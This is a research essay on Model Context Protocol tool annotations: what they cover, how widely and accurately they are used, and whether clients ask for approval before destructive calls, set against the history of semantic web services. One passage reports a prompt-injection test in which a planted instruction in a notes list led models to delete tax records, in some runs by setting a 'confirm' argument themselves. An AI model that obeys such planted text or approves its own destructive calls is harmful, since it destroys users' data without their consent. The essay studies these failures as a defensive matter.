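A tool that charges a card is the hardest to label. According to the documentation for Model Context Protocol's C# library, a tool whose destructiveHint is false "performs only additive updates". A payment adds a transaction to the bank's records and deletes nothing, so "false" is literally correct. But the customer may be unable to get the money back. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. When the agent discovers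 that it has overspent, it can cancel the hotel but not the nonrefundable flight.

Another provider could honestly label the same payment as destructive, because the charge also replaces the customer's old balance with a lower one. Whether an update is "additive" depends on whether the provider is thinking of the list of transactions or the balance. Either way, the customer still doesn't know whether anybody can undo the payment.

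Under the literal reading, labeling a tool more carefully can also remove a useful warning. Suppose a client follows MCP's defaults and warns the user only about destructive tools. It warns about a payment tool with no hints because it assumes the tool is destructive. If the provider then adds `destructiveHint: false`, the warning disappears.

Automatic labeling can produce the same result. StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software, derives the hints from tags that describe each action's effects. According to StackOne's *mcp tool annotations*, its software sets destructiveHint to true when any tag is "delete". A payment would therefore not be labeled destructive unless somebody tagged it as a deletion or changed the label by hand.

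HTTP and WSDL avoid the problem because they do not distinguish additive changes from destructive ones. A payment commits the customer to something, so it is not "safe" and should not use GET. An MCP client can get the same protection by asking the user before every call to a tool that is not read-only, but it would then also ask before harmless additions, such as saving a draft.

Whether a payment is idempotent depends on the tool's design. If a reply gets lost and the client repeats the call, the customer may pay an invoice twice. Many payment systems prevent this with an idempotency key, an identifier the client includes in the request so that the provider can recognize a repeat. A tool that requires such a key could accurately set idempotentHint to true. But as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the hint does not supply the key or show which argument contains it. The client has to find that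 argument in the tool's input format.

### Hints compared with an OWL-S effect

For the credit card service in the OWL-S draft, the hints would be four values, and most of what its two Results described would be missing:

- **Objects.** The hints do not identify the card, the buyer or the thing purchased.
- **Amounts.** A $5 charge and a $5,000 charge have the same label.
- **Conditions.** The hints do not show that an $80 purchase on a card with a $50 limit will fail without changing anything.
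- **Replies.** The hints do not connect a confirmation number with a completed purchase, so they do not help a client work out what happened after the call.

A planner could not use the hints to arrange the trip to Chicago, because no hint specifies that a flight gets the traveler to the hotel's city. In an AI agent, the language model plans the trip using the tools' descriptions and general knowledge about travel. The hints are useful only for deciding how carefully to treat a call.

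Even for that purpose, it matters that the labels omit amounts. Both bookings in Trofimov and Novikov's example could be labeled perfectly, and the client still couldn't determine from the labels that €900 and €700 together exceed the budget. To catch the mistake before making the calls, it would have to get the prices from another source and add them up.

Trofimov and Novikov also list eight ways in which an agent's actions can leave the world in an inconsistent state, such as paying twice or refunding a payment that never went through. For each one, they identify what a tool's interface would have to provide to prevent it, such as a way to check whether an earlier call succeeded, a temporary hold that expires, or a declared way to undo an action. Among the hints, only idempotentHint expresses any of these, and only partially. In November 2025 MCP added experimental "tasks", which let a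 client check on a call that is still running. Tasks help when a reply is lost, unless that reply is the one that tells the client how to find the task.

In exchange, the hints are simple. A provider answers at most four questions without building an ontology or writing a formula. A client needs no logical reasoner or mediator, because the hints have the same names and meanings for every tool. `readOnlyHint: true` is also a complete description in the sense that mattered for the online bookshop, because it rules out every change to the environment.

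Each tool's labels are also fixed, whatever arguments the client sends. A provider might offer one file tool whose "action" argument can be "list" or "delete". An accurate label has to cover the worst case, so a cautious client would ask for permission even to list files. The provider can avoid this by splitting the tool in two. OWL-S could describe both cases in one process by giving each Result its own condition.

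### The dispute over untrusted hints

The main objection to the hints, raised before MCP adopted them, was that clients could not trust them. A provider can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol cannot detect this. During the review of the proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it. Since they could not, he wrote, "I wonder how a client makes use of this flag". Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including a tool's display title.

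The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and require clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Each client decides which servers to trust and how much weight to give their hints. A company can rely on labels from a server it runs and disregard those from a server that an employee found online. According to the project's blog post, most clients do not make this distinction and trust any server the user chooses to install.

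Hosmer's position follows almost directly from the defaults. A client that already assumes the worst about an unlabeled tool learns nothing from destructiveHint: true. Only the reassuring values change its behavior, and a dishonest provider would falsify those. For such a client, ignoring an untrusted server's hints is the same as applying the defaults. A warning from an untrusted server helps only a client that would otherwise have made the call without asking.

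The project advises using hints for convenience and technical restrictions for guarantees. If an agent must never send data out of a company, for example, the company should block the network connection instead of depending on a label. Hints from a trusted server can still save users from approving every harmless search.

### Proposals to add more labels

By March 2026 MCP's contributors had submitted five formal proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Two of them, numbers 1913 and 1984, had reached the draft stage. Number 1913 would add labels for trust and for sensitive data. Contributors at GitHub and OpenAI based it on gaps they had found while using MCP in their products. Number 1984 would add a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The other three each proposed a single hint: unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint.

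An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare, Anthropic and other companies formed to consider these proposals together. The group proposed judging a new annotation partly by what a client would do differently because of it. Jonathan Hefner, an MCP maintainer, had said it was unclear to him how a client's behavior would change under an early draft of the governance proposal. The group also proposed checking whether the annotation is useful only if it is true. If so, the project suggests enforcing it through access controls or the software that runs the tool.

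None of the proposals had become part of the standard vocabulary by the summer. A May copy of the Model Context Protocol group's charter refers to six proposals and lists 1862, 1913, 1984 and 2417 as drafts. A July copy still lists 1862 and 1913 as drafts. Trofimov and Novikov, writing in September, also describe a vocabulary of four hints. Proposal 1862 would help with tools whose effects depend on their arguments, such as the file tool that can list or delete.

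### How many tools have labels

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, gives the best estimate of how many tools lack annotations on servers that run on the user's own computer. He randomly selected 400 of the 7,258 active servers in MCP's official registry that providers distribute through npm, a large catalog of JavaScript software. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying a password, and 195 worked. They offered 2,766 tools, of which 1,626 (58.8 percent) had no annotations.

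Of the 194 working servers that offered any tools, 72 had labels on every tool and 122 had labels on none, so providers seem to decide about labels once for the whole server. Afsar cautions that servers with only some labeled tools may still exist, since an earlier run found four. His sample also covers a type of server that makes up a shrinking share of the registry, 30.7 percent of all entries in August 2026. The servers of this type that failed to start may have been labeled differently.

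Trofimov and Novikov contacted all 9,234 remotely hosted servers in a July 2026 copy of the registry and received lists of tools from 4,838. Of the 98,291 tools listed, 74.0 percent had at least one hint. But a single publisher accounted for 45.0 percent of the tools and had set all four hints on each of them. Of the remaining tools, 52.8 percent had at least one hint. The count leaves out servers they could not reach and those that run locally, so it complements Afsar's sample.

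*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found much lower coverage in a smaller sample of popular projects. Its 100 servers came from GitHub search results that the researchers ranked by popularity and screened by hand. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools, or 17.5 percent, used annotations. By contrast, Afsar found better coverage in a hand-picked set of well-known servers than in his random sample, with only 41.5 percent of tools in the hand-picked set lacking annotations. That set had just 16 working servers, so it is weak evidence that popular servers have better labels.

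A tool's hint can also be uninformative. In Trofimov and Novikov's census, 65.8 percent of tools set destructiveHint, but most of these were read-only tools, for which the hint has no meaning. Only 12.9 percent of all tools set it where it applied. Tools labeled destructive made up 3.1 percent of the total, so about three-quarters of the applicable labels were non-destructive. Some of these may belong to payment or messaging tools whose providers read "additive" literally.

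### Who asks before a destructive call

A label protects the user only if some program acts on it. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of both servers and clients to find out whether either prompts a person for confirmation before a destructive call. They used a broader definition of "destructive" than MCP's, counting any tool that could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

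For the servers, Yao and colleagues took 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, the 200 most popular and 800 chosen at random from the rest. A program identified possibly destructive tools, and two language models independently classified a sample of them, with a third resolving disagreements. After correcting for tools the program had missed, the team estimated that 90 percent of destructive tools had no confirmation step on the server (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95 percent). About 70 percent had neither a confirmation step nor a destructive label, and 20 percent had only the label. The split between these two groups is much less certain than their total.

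Most of the remaining tools asked for confirmation that the language model could give by itself, for example by setting an argument called "confirm" to true. A server can instead use *elicitation*, an MCP feature that sends the user a question through the client. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that did this by default before a destructive action. Of these, 130 could still run without a person's approval if the client could not show the question.

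The clients did not make up for this. Of 41 popular open-source clients, 32 had no approval step by default: all 16 software development kits (SDKs) for building agents and 16 of the 25 applications. Only one client, the coding agent Codex CLI, used destructiveHint to decide whether to ask for approval. Visual Studio Code, a code editor, skipped its usual prompt for tools marked read-only. Most of the other clients asked about every call or about none, so a destructive label made no difference.

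Yao and colleagues then paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7 percent of the pairs, the call would run without enforced approval. The figure fell to 47.5 percent when they added seven closed-source applications, which they assessed from documentation. They chose the applications for their popularity and gave each one equal weight, so these are not percentages of users or calls. The results describe default settings, which a user or company can change.

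They tested the danger with a small server that kept a list of notes. The user asked the agent to list the notes and delete one called "old draft", but the list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Of five inexpensive language models, one never deleted the tax records, and the other four did in 479 of 960 runs. When the delete tool had only a label marking it as destructive, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded. The label was correct, but none of the four SDKs in the test acted on it.

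Clients could make much better use of the existing hints. If every application asked for approval before calling any tool not labeled read-only or non-destructive, the share of pairs without approval would fall from 60.7 to 5.4 percent. But among the tools that the program flagged and the models then judged not to be destructive, the share of pairs that prompt the user would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 percent. More accurate read-only labels would reduce these unnecessary prompts, but labeling more tools as destructive would not, because clients already treat unlabeled tools as destructive.

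A larger study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), also found that most clients lack an approval step. The researchers used a language model to classify the code of 1,723 client applications from GitHub, all with at least 10 stars. Only 37.2 percent had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. The model's labels matched the researchers' own in more than 95 percent of the cases they checked. Majeed and colleagues looked at whether the code contains an approval step, whereas Yao and colleagues examined whether it runs by default.

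A provider cannot count on a correct label to remove a permission prompt, because the label is a hint that clients are free to distrust. In *MCP Annotations Being Ignored*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, developers complained that ChatGPT displayed a "write" badge next to tools they had marked read-only and requested permission to use them. These reports come from only a few users.

### How accurate the labels are

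None of these studies made a large-scale comparison of all four hints with what the tools do. The closest measurement, in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to compare the ordinary-language descriptions of tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. It found an inconsistency in 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.93 percent. Excluding tools with no description, the rate was 11.20 percent.

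About a quarter of the inconsistencies were undeclared side effects, such as changing a file's permissions or sending data to an outside service. Many of the others were claims about features that did not exist. One tool for trading on an exchange was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order, but its code placed the order immediately. A client that relied on this description would skip its own confirmation and let the trade go through.

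The true rate of inconsistency may be lower than Shi and colleagues report. In a test on real tools with known answers, 96 percent of the inconsistencies their program reported were genuine, but their figures imply that about half the tools in that test were inconsistent. Far fewer tools in the full collection are inconsistent, so false alarms would make up a larger share of the reports there.

Yao and colleagues' work gives a rough idea of how often the hints themselves are wrong. In the 5.4 percent of pairs that would still run without approval, providers had labeled destructive tools read-only or non-destructive. When Yao and colleagues included the destructive tools their program had missed, the figure for all 41 clients rose to at least 10.6 percent.

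Some of these labels may not be errors. Two people who checked a sample of the classifications thought the language models had called some reversible or harmless actions destructive. The researchers also counted sending a message and moving money as destructive, while MCP's wording allows a provider to call both additive. Anyone measuring the accuracy of destructiveHint first has to decide whether a payment tool that sets it to false is mislabeled.

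## What the history does and does not predict for agent tools

The history of semantic web services suggests a pessimistic forecast for consequence labels on agent tools. The argument has four steps:

1. Describing a service's effects costs the provider work, which pays off only if clients use the description.
2. Almost no clients used effect descriptions in the 2000s, so almost no providers wrote them.
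3. Tool providers are in the same position, because they do the labeling and few clients use the labels.
4. Tool labels will therefore be sparse or unreliable too, unless the costs or rewards change.

Step 2 is the best-supported explanation of the low adoption, though not a certain one. Step 3 is true of most open-source clients. In 39 of the 41 that Yao and colleagues examined, labeling a tool as destructive did not change how the client handled the call. None of the tools in Afsar's random sample had a serious error in its input format, which a client needs to make a call, but most had no hints, which a client can do without. WSDL files and effect formulas once showed the same division.

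The history does not support the words "or unreliable" in step 4, because too few effect descriptions existed for anyone to learn whether widespread ones would have been true. That part of the forecast depends instead on the facts that providers can gain from a false label and that MCP has no way of checking labels.

### Five differences between agent tools and web services

Labels are far easier to write than formulas, which weakens the forecast somewhat, but providers ignored WSDL-S even though it had already reduced an effect to a single reference. Labels that are easy to write can also be uninformative. In the census by Trofimov and Novikov, one combination of values (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent, open-world) accounted for 39.9 percent of all tools, but only 7.3 percent excluding the largest publisher. This implies that the publisher gave about four-fifths of its 44,227 tools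 identical labels. The labels may well be correct, because a company that offers data lookups could have thousands of read-only tools, but we can't tell from the count whether anybody considered each tool.

Approval prompts matter more, because they give a label an immediate use. Anthropic, whose assistant Claude is a major MCP client, tells providers that the hints "determine auto-permissions in Claude". Read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt the user. The provider of a search tool can therefore spare its users many interruptions by setting one value. No semantic web services client offered such a benefit on any scale, so the prediction that labels will be sparse is considerably weaker for agent tools, at least among providers who want to reach Claude's users. The benefit also gives more reason to expect that some labels will be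 false, because a tool labeled read-only can skip the prompts even if the label is wrong.

According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmation prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing, which restricts what the agent can reach. Companies that deploy agents for their staff want more labels than MCP has.

Many agent tools are also already in daily use, but this weakens the forecast only slightly. Majeed and colleagues cite an analysis by Stein of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that change something rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Semantic web services needed descriptions before they could be useful, whereas agents already work without labels, so developers can build clients before labels exist. Daily use makes labels more valuable, but it doesn't give any particular provider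 a reason to supply them. Ordinary web services were also widely used inside companies, and that did not lead their owners to describe effects.

Effect labels in semantic web services were meant for composing services, while labels on agent tools are meant for deciding which calls need approval. This makes a scarcity of labels less likely, because providers do not need a shared ontology that can connect a flight booking to a hotel booking. But inaccurate labels become more of a problem. An approval label has to cover every serious effect, and a false one is harder to notice than a faulty plan because the call succeeds without a prompt for approval.

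Finally, language models can draft the labels, and perhaps much richer descriptions as well.

### Contracts written by language models

In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tested whether models can write the kind of description that OWL-S providers did not write. They created 100 synthetic tools for calendars, email, files and other subjects, including some deliberately confusing alternatives, and gave each a reference contract. A contract lists the facts a tool requires and produces, a risk label (such as low, medium or high) and, optionally, a cost. They then asked several models to reconstruct the contracts from increasing amounts of evidence.

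| Evidence | Preconditions (F1) | Effects (F1) | Risk label correct | Whole contract correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's name | 0.77 | 0.86 | 63% | 43% |
| Also its description | 0.72 | 0.86 | 67% | 44% |
| Also its input and output format | 0.99 | 0.80 | 67% | 54% |
| Also its documentation | 1.00 | 0.77 | 67% | 51% |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses entries or adds wrong ones. Giving the models input and output formats made their preconditions almost perfect but their effects worse. For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the reference contract has the identifier of one event, because the tool for updating an event needs it. Adding execution traces, which record the state before and after each call, largely fixed this. With documentation and traces, Claude Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98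 for effects.

Babu and Iyer then used these contracts to decide which tools an agent could see at each step of 102 tasks. On average across four models, agents that saw all 100 tools completed 77.5 percent of the tasks. Agents completed 99.0 percent with the reference contracts, which left one visible tool per step, and 98.0 percent with the contracts written by Opus. The contracts also cut the text the models had to process by about 90 percent.

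The result is promising for composition, although the test conditions were favorable. The tools were simulated, and the traces came mainly from correct solutions to benchmark tasks, so the contracts may reflect the same workflows that the agents later had to complete. The models also had to use a fixed vocabulary chosen in advance. Semantic web services had the same problem with ontologies on a larger scale, and Babu and Iyer acknowledge that defining such a vocabulary is itself a challenge.

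The results are less encouraging for approval. Babu and Iyer count an event identifier as an effect, whereas OWL-S would treat it as an output, so a high score for effects does not show that a model can recognize a charge to a card. The closest thing in the contract to a consequence label is the risk label, which the models got right only about two-thirds of the time, and documentation did not help. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review these labels, because an action's risk depends on the user's intentions, permissions and company policy.

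A client could also use a language model to judge calls without labels from the provider. Qwen Code, one of the clients that Yao and colleagues examined, already uses one by default to decide whether a call may proceed. But a client usually sees only what the provider sends, and a false description can mislead a model just as a false label can mislead a simple program. Models therefore weaken the prediction that labels will be sparse. Unless somebody also gives them the tool's code or a record of what the tool did, they do little to weaken the prediction that labels will be unreliable.

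### Whether natural-language descriptions are enough

Polleres and colleagues argue that language models have automated discovery, composition and mediation, which semantic web services could not do. A model reads the tools' descriptions, chooses a tool, decides the order of calls, and translates between the terms that different tools use. For example, it would treat a ticket to ORD as a ticket to Chicago without anyone writing a mediator rule.

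In their view, this comes "at the cost of reduced transparency and control". It is hard to tell why a model chose a tool or how it arrived at a plan. When a call fails or turns out to be redundant, there is no formal contract to consult. They argue this without measuring the loss, but the mechanism is plausible. A planner could list the preconditions and effects that led it to book the flight before the hotel, and a person could check each one.

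They also point out that most agents work with a fixed set of tools, which makes discovery trivial. Much of the 2001 vision, in which programs encounter unfamiliar services on the open web, therefore remains untested. A user who installs an MCP server has already chosen its provider, somewhat like a company that buys from a supplier it knows. Such familiarity reduced the need for effect descriptions in the 2000s and could reduce demand for labels now.

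The argument for relying on ordinary language is that it takes little effort to write and models understand it. In their slides, Polleres and colleagues list among the gains that "a few natural-language examples replace ontologies". If a description states that a tool permanently deletes a file, a model hardly needs a destructive label as well. Providers also have a reason to write good descriptions. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), models chose between servers that did the same thing. A server whose description met the paper's quality standard had a 72 percent chance of being chosen, compared with a baseline of 20 percent.

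So far this incentive has not always produced good descriptions. Of the 10,831 servers that Wang and colleagues collected, 3,449 had a wrong description of some parameter's meaning and 3,093 lacked a description of what a tool returns. Developers seemed to write the descriptions last, after the code.

Ordinary language seems sufficient for choosing and combining tools, but less suitable for deciding whether to approve their use. Providers get more calls by explaining clearly what a tool is good for, but not by disclosing that a purchase comes with a subscription. Leaving approval to a model is also risky, because other text can influence it. In one of the tests by Yao and colleagues, the server deleted a note only if the model set an argument called "confirm" to true. The planted instruction did not mention this argument, yet in 127 of 169 attempts at the unauthorized deletion, the models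 set it and the note was deleted. A few lines of ordinary code that prompt the user about every tool not labeled read-only would behave the same way every time, though they would still depend on the label being true.

### Coverage will rise where popular clients require labels

This prediction follows directly from the contrast between schema.org, which search engines rewarded, and OWL-S, which no popular client did.

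Anthropic and OpenAI now have similar leverage, because both run directories through which providers can reach the two companies' users, and both require hints. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing annotations are the most common problem and account for 30 percent of rejections from its directory. OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection". In *MCP submission blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complains of being stuck at a form that requires an explicit true or false for three hints on every tool.

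Coverage inside these directories should be nearly complete because of their rules, so it is a poor test of the prediction. The official MCP registry is a better test because it contains many tools with no hints. If the prediction is right, registry servers that also appear in a company's directory should have much better coverage than the rest. Neither Afsar nor Trofimov and Novikov made this comparison. Finding no difference would refute the prediction, as would finding that coverage rose equally fast among servers whose providers never applied to a directory.

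### Clients and providers will keep waiting for each other

Neither vendors nor providers of semantic web services had a reason to go first, and there is a parallel in how MCP software handles confirmation. Yao and colleagues cite a server for QGIS, a mapping program, that skips its own confirmation step by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Most of the open-source clients they examined do not gate such calls. Twelve of the 16 software development kits in their sample provide an option or a hook for approval, but each application's developer has to set it up.

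Without outside pressure, most open-source clients will probably still ignore destructive labels at the end of 2027. A repeat survey of the same 41 clients would refute this if it found that most used the hints by default, even though no directory, law or change to MCP required them to. The prediction could be wrong because Codex CLI and Visual Studio Code already use some hints, and several companies in MCP's interest group build both clients and servers, so they would benefit from their own labels without waiting for other companies.

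### Small vocabularies will outlast rich ones

HTTP's methods have survived for decades, while OWL-S and WSMO ended within a few years. Being small was not enough for a standard to succeed, though, since SAWSDL was also small and few providers used it.

MCP's maintainers have deliberately kept the vocabulary small, and in practice it is even smaller. OpenAI's form requires three of the four hints, all but the one for idempotence. Anthropic requires every tool to have either the read-only or the destructive hint. Even a single distinction can be useful. The Model Context Protocol project reports that about 17 percent of users of GitHub's server turn on its read-only mode, while no MCP client lets users filter tools by their hints.

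Some companies use richer vocabularies internally. StackOne's tags distinguish read, write, delete, search and execute, but other companies' clients receive only the standard hints. We would expect this if detailed labels are useful mainly to the companies that define them.

The proposals for labels about trust, sensitive data and governance will test this prediction. The prediction would be wrong if MCP adopted one of the larger sets of labels and, within two years, most labeled tools used that set and several major clients changed their behavior because of it. This is a real possibility because some companies want more detailed labels.

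### Wide coverage will not make labels accurate

The best historical support comes from HTTP, because every request has a method and some websites still used GET for deletions. The errors experts made in their published effect formulas are weaker support, since formulas are much harder to get right than yes-or-no values.

Directories can require a label more easily than they can ensure it is true. Anthropic automatically scans every submitted server for compliance with its policies, but its reviewers functionally test each tool only for servers being considered for "Verified" status. OpenAI rejected one submission because its annotations did not appear to match the tool's behavior, according to feedback a developer quotes in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*. OpenAI also asked for a justification of each value.

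Shi and colleagues, who found that about a tenth of ordinary-language descriptions did not match the code, suggest that registries check this match before listing a tool. Their definition of a mismatch treats functions and side effects differently. The functions a tool claims must be exactly those it has. For side effects, with Ψ standing for a set of effects, the requirement is only:

Ψ(actual) ⊆ Ψ(claimed)

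The description must mention every effect that occurs, but it may also mention effects that do not occur. This rule suits approval, where an unnecessary warning does little harm but an omission can do a lot. A directory that had access to the code and checked every submission this way could make labels much more accurate.

To refute the prediction, researchers would have to compare labels with behavior in a random sample of tools at least twice, and find that the share of state-changing tools falsely labeled read-only fell to nearly zero as coverage rose. They should test the read-only hint because clients disagree about what the destructive hint means, so the same value could be right for one client and wrong for another. MCP lets a provider label a tool non-destructive if it only adds things, but under Anthropic's checklist, any tool that modifies or deletes data should be labeled destructive.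 Anthropic does not have to decide how to label payments, an especially awkward case, because its directory does not accept tools that transfer money.

### Formal contracts will survive mainly within one organization

In the planning experiments that worked, the same researchers controlled the client and wrote the descriptions. Petrie and Bussler expected combined services to succeed in managed "service parks" for similar reasons. A single owner can choose the vocabulary, benefit from the work of writing descriptions, and correct false ones.

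The newer evidence mostly fits the history. Trofimov and Novikov reviewed several systems that help agents recover from failed or conflicting actions, for example by undoing a booking. These systems need information about whether repeating a call is harmless and which operation reverses another. They get it from declarations in their own software, not from the tool's provider through a shared interface. MCP's maintainers suggest that a label useful only where one organization runs both server and client could go in a separate field for private data, which other clients will not be able to interpret.

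*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) is a possible counterexample, because it proposes formal contracts between separate parties. The parties can restrict a tool *T* with a precondition, which gives it a new rule for when it may change the state of the world from *s* to *s′* on input *i*:

Allowed(i, s, s′) = Pre(i, s) ∧ D(i, s, s′)

Here *D* contains the changes that the original tool could make. The restricted tool can make them only if the precondition is true beforehand. In OWL-S, by contrast, a false precondition left the outcome undefined. A "settlement" tool can release money from escrow once a formally stated goal is true. For conditions that are hard to formalize, such as whether a hotel is suitable, the contract can specify an "expert", which may be a language model.

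Unlike an OWL-S description, a contract like this determines who gets paid, so both sides have a reason to write it carefully. They also have to agree on terms only for their own transaction, not for a whole industry. But *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is a proposal and does not show that companies will adopt the idea. The prediction would fail if independent providers regularly published formal preconditions and effects, and clients from other companies relied on them for ordinary purchases.

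### Limits of the comparison

All of these predictions are based mostly on something close to a single case. OWL-S, WSMO, SWSF, WSDL-S and SAWSDL shared many designers and depended on the same idea of web services at about the same time, so their failures are much weaker evidence than five independent failures would be. HTTP and schema.org provide some contrast, but we chose them knowing they had succeeded, which makes it easy to find a lesson in them. Starting from food labels, which governments require, or from the privacy labels in app stores might have led us to put more weight on regulation or the power of store owners.

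The reason semantic web services failed is also uncertain. If providers did not take part because no client rewarded them for it, the comparison with agent tools is close. If companies did not want software to deal with unfamiliar services, the history is less relevant to agents, because people already use agents to take actions.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is not an independent test of the predictions, because it helped to suggest them. For example, the directories' requirements were already in place when the predictions were made. Only later measurements can test the predictions properly, and conditions may change before anyone makes those measurements. According to Afsar, the official registry grew 46 percent between July 14 and August 22, 2026, from 16,548 to 24,135 servers. Public semantic web services never grew nearly that fast, so their history is a poor guide to how quickly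 tool providers' habits might change.
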